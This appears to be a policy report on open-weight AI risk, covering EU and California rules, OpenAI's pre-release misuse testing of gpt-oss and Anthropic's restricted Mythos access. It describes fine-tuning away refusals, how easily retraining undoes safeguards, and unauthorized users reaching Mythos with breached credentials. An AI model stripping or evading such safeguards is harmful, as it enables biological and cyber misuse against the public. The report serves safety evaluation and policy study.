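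The exemption exists because publishing a model gives regulators and customers information they would otherwise have to request, so publication can replace some paperwork. It doesn't make the model any less able to help with an attack, which is why the treatment differs.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they may have to notify it before training starts. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

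Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the calculation works. Meta reported that it trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A common approximation allows six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta's published figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and letting anyone download it does not change that. Meta has until August 2027 to comply, as do other providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

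A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Its safeguards do not count, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. The rule is especially sensible for open models, since users can remove the safeguards.

The comparison with the most advanced models is less reassuring because the European Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A model with Llama 3.1's abilities could have counted as highly capable in 2024 but not in 2026, even though it would be equally useful to an attacker in both years. NTIA's weapon example avoided this problem by using a fixed limit.

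Computing power is also an imperfect measure of ability, as the Commission acknowledges. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same approximation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most of its tests. The Commission can designate smaller models to cover such cases, but someone has to notice the model's abilities first, and the weights may already be public by then.

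### Which licences count as open-source

To claim the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights as well as information about its architecture and use, and must not monetise the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it sets a maximum number of users. It may require users to give credit or to share their versions on the same terms. It may also include proportionate, non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses.

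Meta's terms for Llama 2 restricted dangerous uses and required the largest companies to get Meta's permission. Under the guidelines, a narrow ban on dangerous uses can be compatible with the exemption, but the permission requirement is not. Meta kept that requirement for Llama 3.1, so even the small versions of that model would not qualify as open-source.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy

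Fine-tuning a model does not usually make someone its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which set an indicative threshold, a downstream developer becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

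The limit for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take around 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 500,000 times less. Someone could badly damage the model's safeguards while staying far below the limit.

Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that the threshold applies only to downstream developers. When the original developer continues training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the original duties continue.

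The one-third rule protects the many small businesses that adapt open models for ordinary purposes. But it measures the effort put into a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. A hospital that puts a lot of effort into teaching a model medical terminology may be closer to the limit than a criminal who trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Ordinary criminal law and liability rules still apply to people who misuse a model, because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act. But the Act's duties to test for and reduce systemic risk stay with the original provider, who may not know that a modified copy exists. The provider can realistically deal with such copies only in advance, by testing what its model could do after someone else fine-tunes it.

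### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

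In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it used this power against a closed model, the developer could switch off the service for everyone in the EU. An open developer could only have the best-known copies taken down, as Meta did after the first Llama leaked.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026 by sending providers requests for information, as Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of them, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission said the following week that more than thirty companies had received a request, but did not name them. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

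In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. She didn't name the Chinese companies or say whether they publish their models' weights.

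At least one open-weight developer quite likely received a request. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a duty that also applies to open-source providers. But by late November no one had publicly confirmed such a request, and there was no public sign of a fine or an order against an open-weight provider.

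The Commission's publicly known follow-up was to ask two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers asking the Commission to go further by using its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to check providers' statements about their computing use and test results, since the Act's strictest duties depend on those statements.

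### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The cost test would have kept the bill from covering start-ups and universities as computing became cheaper. Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen outside the bill because its training took less than two-fifths of 10²⁶ operations.

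Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and build in the ability to shut everything down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

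SB 1047 contained a version of the marginal-risk test. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources without the model.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered training, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer that released its model openly therefore had to be able to shut down copies on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

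The duty of care reached further, applying to derivatives in general, including unmodified copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned cheaply. A fine-tuner became the responsible developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. For a model just above the bill's main threshold, that compute requirement is close to the EU's limit of one-third. Below the limit, unlike the EU, California would have expected the original developer to take reasonable care over what small modifiers might do, and its attorney general could have sued a developer that did not.

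Suppose someone spent $50,000 removing the refusals from a covered open model, then used it to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid. The attack alone would not have meant that the developer had violated SB 1047. A court would have considered what the developer knew before release, whether it had tested how the model behaved after fine-tuning, and whether its precautions were reasonable.

### Objections and amendments

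Developers of open models and their supporters objected most strongly to the shutdown requirement and to being held responsible for other people's changes to their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to build on a model if somebody could switch it off. Meta told Wiener that the bill would endanger the open models that start-ups and small businesses rely on. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology.

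Li's objection was stronger against the early drafts, which did not clearly limit the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Wiener amended the bill to make that limit explicit, so people who had downloaded a model had no reason to expect the developer to shut it down.

Other amendments softened the duty of care. The bill no longer required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury or to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, a phrase critics read as close to a guarantee. Legislators also dropped a proposed new regulator, protected people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and largely limited the attorney general to seeking penalties where harm had occurred or was imminent.

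The objection about modified copies still applied after these changes. Wiener answered that Californians could already sue a company whose carelessness harmed them, so the bill added little. That is a fair reply for a model that testing shows to be incapable of critical harm, since the developer could publish the weights after doing the tests and the paperwork. It is weaker for a model capable of such harm, because an open developer could not monitor use or ban users, which a closed developer could cite as reasonable precautions. An open developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make refusals harder to remove, but if those measures did not work well enough, the only reasonable precaution left might be to withhold the weights. The bill could therefore have prevented the open release of the most dangerous models, although it did not ban open release.

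Whether that is a flaw depends on the third premise of the case for gatekeeping. Someone who accepts that some models are too dangerous to publish would expect a law about critical harm to stop their release. Meta worried that developers unsure how a court would judge them would also hold back models that were safe to publish.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main reason was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not give the bill's treatment of open models as his reason.

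DeepSeek-V3, released three months later, supported his point about size, since its training used about a thirtieth of the computation needed to come under SB 1047. But a poor threshold is a reason to improve it or, as the EU did, add a way to designate smaller models. It does not show that large models need no safety duties.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The law requires developers to publish information about their models' safety, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

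### Duties before and after release

A developer of open models can meet many of the duties in the AI Act and SB 1047 before publishing a model, but others depend on control that the developer gives up by publishing it.

| Duty | Where it appears | What an open developer can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the training data and respect copyright | AI Act | Comply in full, since this concerns its own conduct |
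| Test for dangerous capabilities | Both | Test again, but without being able to act on copies already taken |
| Protect the weights from theft | Both | Nothing useful for a model it has published |
| Maintain safeguards against misuse | Both | Improve new versions only |
| Report serious incidents | Both | Report what it learns from users, researchers or the news |
| Shut down, withdraw or recall the model | Both, in different forms | Stop its own service and remove its own downloads |

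The EU has adjusted some of its expectations for open models. Providers that follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, need to protect a model's weights only until they make them public. The Code's suggested ways of monitoring a model without seeing users' requests include watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. These methods may reveal a popular modified version or a widespread attack, but probably not one person working in private.

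The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life is harder to adapt to open models, because an open developer that discovers a new danger after release can only warn people and publish a safer version. It therefore has to use testing before release to address risks that a closed developer can handle over months of monitoring and updates. It has to consider what skilled people could do with the model by fine-tuning it or by using tools that don't exist yet.

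SB 1047 would also have given cloud companies a small gatekeeping role. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines they were using. But running or fine-tuning an open model takes far less computing power than training one, so most people who misused a downloaded copy would have stayed well below that level.

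## gpt-oss and testing for misuse before an irreversible release

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, to do more safety testing. It published them on 5 August, almost six years after it released the full GPT-2. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but fits on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. On general benchmarks the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

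OpenAI would not be able to change or withdraw gpt-oss after release, as it could with o4-mini, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous other people could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. The team, all at OpenAI, modified gpt-oss-120b themselves and tested the result.

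### Training the model to do harm

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

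Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who lacked the means to train an equivalent model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. It then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking. It did not release any of these versions.

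For comparison, they used o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. They tested o3's biology skills without its refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted service. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### Results in biology and hacking

The biology tests covered both written knowledge and the practical judgement that scientists acquire in a laboratory.

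| Biology test | Experts' score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | The modified gpt-oss beat the experts; the released version scored zero because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models scored between the two |
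| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All models scored higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | All models scored lower |

The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every biology test except the multiple-choice one, where Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test too.

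SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Training made less difference in hacking. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text, and kept a professional-level set for the final test. On that set, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly because of general problems such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

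An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with this formula:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in similar ways. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

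OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It decided to publish the weights.

### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its method: SecureBio; METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; and Daniel Kang, who has researched hacking by AI agents. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the team.

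Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and based the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers the models could not have seen online.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to use better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little gain. The second was to drop the test on published procedures from its risk thresholds. OpenAI thought this test measured something no other test did. The third was to count a closed model's refusals as failures when comparing it with gpt-oss. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these tests, most of which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

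The reviewers could improve the test but had no say over the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for deciding on the release under its own framework, without external oversight. OpenAI at least published its method, so others could dispute it. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

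### How far the result can be trusted

If the modified model had reached High, OpenAI would have had strong evidence against releasing it. Its failure to reach High is weaker evidence for release, because it shows only that one team did not reach the threshold with the methods it tried in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

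Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several ways they might have underestimated the model. Their specialist training data was small and incomplete, and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools, did not combine gpt-oss with other models, and did not try to restore the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data. They also tried several other ways to improve its hacking performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

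Later tools could make the most difference in hacking, because better scaffolding might correct some of the behavior that limited gpt-oss. Cheaper computing would also let attackers run the model for longer. In 2026 research that Zhang cites, AISI found that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, and that earlier tests had allowed too little. Since OpenAI can't update copies people already have, it needed a safety margin large enough to cover several years of better tools, and a result just short of High would not have provided one.

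The finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is more reliable. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models for harm or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when Moonshot and Alibaba released them during the review. SecureBio had finished its analysis before these models came out. They came close enough to gpt-oss for OpenAI to conclude that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. A developer that waits long enough can therefore pass the second test without making its model safer, as long as its competitors keep releasing models.

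Any test of marginal risk weakens as the baseline set by existing open models rises. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could reach high or critical capability without any one of them making a clear leap, so developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold served as a measure of absolute risk, but OpenAI wrote it and can revise it.

### The modified versions that appeared afterwards

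After the release, people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, according to Özcan and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger model at more than three million a month.

These versions show that OpenAI's test needed to assume that attackers would remove the refusals. Because the test did assume this, they are not evidence that it failed. If OpenAI had tested only the released model, it would have recorded a score of zero on the long questions about biological threats, even though anyone could soon have downloaded a version that answered them.

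Few other developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The developers of six reported some selection of training data for safety, but only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing deliberately modified versions. None reported training the model to resist modification. The developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot check unreported work.

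### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. OpenAI removed hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full biology data. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did no worse in biology than its general ability would predict.

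Other researchers have had more success with filtering. Casper and colleagues describe experiments, some by members of their own team, in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of retraining, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

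The two results are compatible. OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the biology data, and a model trained on half as much biology may still learn most of it. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge and is less effective against simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) made a similar distinction in a November update.

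Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that has never learned to find flaws in software can't help fix them either. Even in biology, the protection is incomplete. Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. It is unclear how well such a model would do on a long, realistic task, where it would also have to find the right documents and recognise mistakes.

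### Making safeguards hard to remove

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, or train a model so that later changes don't restore dangerous abilities. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. One step usually covers many examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some of the more durable defences also damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

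Even a defence that withstood thousands of retraining steps might deter few people, because an attacker could run that many in minutes for tens of dollars. The attacker would also need suitable training data, which might be harder to get than computing power, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive.

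### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering also gives every user of a model the same abilities. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model able to discuss advanced virology, which the public version should not do. To serve both groups through filtering, the developer would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

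Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic propose a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They train one model, directing what it learns from each kind of dangerous material into a separate module. They can then switch the modules on or off for different users.

The experiments used models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. With a module switched off, a model had nearly the same abilities as one trained without that module's material. A single training run could therefore replace several separate runs on filtered data.

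An open developer could use this method to publish a model without its dangerous modules and offer the complete version to vetted users through a hosted service. The download would have to exclude the modules, since anyone who had them could switch them on. As with a filtered model, the developer would have to identify the dangerous material correctly, and users could still supply missing knowledge from documents. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary. Their largest model was less than a twentieth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

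Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless cited the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open models safer. He also argued that developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, and that the results should settle how much risk open models add.

### Saying who the attacker is

A misuse test depends on the attacker it assumes. Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, examined the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. One company, Magic, described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and some didn't describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published no such descriptions.

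Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before they begin testing, and gives two examples.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specialist expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
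| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Less than $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

A developer worried about the researcher should test whether the model helps a trained biologist plan and organise a project, because the researcher already has much of the necessary knowledge. For the criminals, it should test whether the model speeds up the study of a target and makes up for missing expertise. Calling both kinds of attacker "moderately capable" would hide this difference and make results from different companies hard to compare, because a model may help one attacker a great deal and another very little.

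Zhang puts the budget of the attacker in OpenAI's test at $1 million to $10 million. But OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who would rarely have that much money or the skill to retrain a model. With open weights, they wouldn't need either, because a well-funded group could modify the model and publish the result, and the graduate researcher with less than $1,000 could download it. Profiles of people who might misuse an open model should therefore account for work that others may do for them.

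The six attributes are a proposal, and developers have not yet shown that using them improves their tests. Evidence for some boundaries between levels is also limited. Zhang based the levels for time partly on a study of terrorist planning in which only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates.

### What a release review should contain

A developer considering an open release should first state which attackers it is concerned about, then test the model with the modifications and tools those attackers could use. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, but concentrated on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues want developers to test other kinds of modification as well, because a safeguard that works against one may fail against another. They acknowledge that there is no standard set of tests, and that nobody knows which modifications to test to get a reliable estimate of the worst case.

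The review should compare the results both with existing models and with a fixed limit on dangerous capability. The developer should set that limit before testing and explain how much room it leaves for better tools. If competitors release new models during the review, the developer should publish the comparison with and without them, so that readers can see whether the new models changed the conclusion.

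Developers that rely on filtered data should report how much they removed and whether this reduced the model's abilities after retraining. OpenAI's disappointing result was useful because it kept others from assuming that halving the biology data had made gpt-oss safer. Outside reviewers should have enough time and access to run their own tests and be free to publish their disagreements. Governments also test some models, but developers still need to test early enough to change the model or cancel the release.

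The review should also include a plan for tracking the model after release. Casper and colleagues suggest building identifying marks into the weights and developing ways to trace a modified model back to its original. But common changes such as fine-tuning can erase existing marks, and tracing every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Better tracking would help researchers learn which modified versions people use and for what, and developers could use that evidence to decide whether to release their next model.

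## Claude Mythos and access limited to chosen users

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before release because it could not take the models back. A developer that lets people use a model without giving them the weights can start with a few users, watch what they do and change the terms later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and described how it should work. In April 2026 Anthropic applied a strict version to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public.

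### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, points out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that publishes the weights gives people both. If it offers the model through a hosted service instead, it can let people use the model, and limit how they use it, without giving them the file.

Shevlane argues that a developer can't get the same result by publishing part of a model and holding back the rest. In 2019, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's replies were often offensive. People who found substitute code online got the whole chatbot, including the offensive replies, and everyone else got nothing they could use. He puts the staged release of GPT-2 in the same category, since the smaller versions were also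 worse at harmless tasks.

Structured access requires two sets of controls. The first set, called use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. A developer can build these into the software, for example by training the model to refuse some requests, or into its procedures, by checking who a customer is and what they want. The second set, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from altering the model or making a copy that lacks the use controls. Meta had only use controls when it vetted applicants for the original Llama.

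Trusted access is a tiered system that gives vetted users capabilities the developer withholds from the public. This works well for hacking capabilities because a request to find a way into a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Vetting lets the developer check who is asking, which the request alone doesn't show.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at writing software also made it good at breaking software, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme also called Project Glasswing.

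Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the reasons for limiting access to Claude Mythos. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and other companies would soon have models just as capable. Anthropic therefore wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as they could before attackers had similar tools.

Some security specialists doubted that Mythos Preview was so unusual. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws, though he offered no evidence for this in the post. In one independent test, eight open models all identified a flaw that Anthropic had publicised.

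Recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, however. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A difference that large is difficult to attribute to effort alone, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

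### Who received access

Anthropic launched the programme with eleven partners: the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation and nine technology companies, namely Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in free usage for the programme and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

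On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

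Choosing users by the reach of their software makes sense when places are scarce, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. It also meant that most of the first users already had security teams.

Bloomberg News reported in April that a few unauthorized users in a private chat group had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. They could use the model, but the report did not suggest that they had taken its weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut them out, whereas Meta could not cut off people who had downloaded Llama's weights.

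### What the partners found and what got fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. It said it could not describe most of the findings without helping attackers.

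More is documented about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. When the model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, and Anthropic or the firm reports it to the project's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, which users then have to install.

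The flaws the model reported were usually real, but it often rated their severity too high. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the project's first public figures. Anthropic (2026) published new figures in November. Both sets include findings from other Claude models.

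| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known fix | 6% | 12% |

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. These rates are rough because the May figure may still contain duplicate reports, many of which Anthropic removed from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some maintainers also fix flaws without telling anyone. But the backlog is real, and it extends well beyond the reported flaws. By November, Claude models had proposed 37,966 possible flaws, of which at least 28,000 had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

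Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix one of the more severe flaws, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7. So some of the defensive work did not need Mythos Preview.

Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had fixes, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not support with details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, checked the public list nearly three weeks after it opened and found only 27 fixed flaws, though Anthropic had claimed 88 published security advisories. The list also omitted the one flaw Anthropic had named in its original announcement.

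Some of that difference was due to timing, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only after maintainers have had time to deal with it. The missing flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was on the list by November. For findings that are still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can later confirm it did not alter the details. The hash is not evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

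### Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking, replaced Mythos Preview for the organisations in Project Glasswing.

Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When one flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place, and the user gets a notice saying so. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had set the classifiers to err on the side of flagging too many requests.

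| User | Requests about hacking | Requests about biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, using Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Approved cyber defender, using Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 answers | Safeguards stay on |
| Approved biology researcher, under a planned programme | Safeguards stay on | The full model answers |

Each group of approved users gets only the abilities its work requires, so someone who steals a biologist's account doesn't also get a hacking tool. This resembles the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested, but Anthropic controls access with classifiers around the model and leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get all the abilities.

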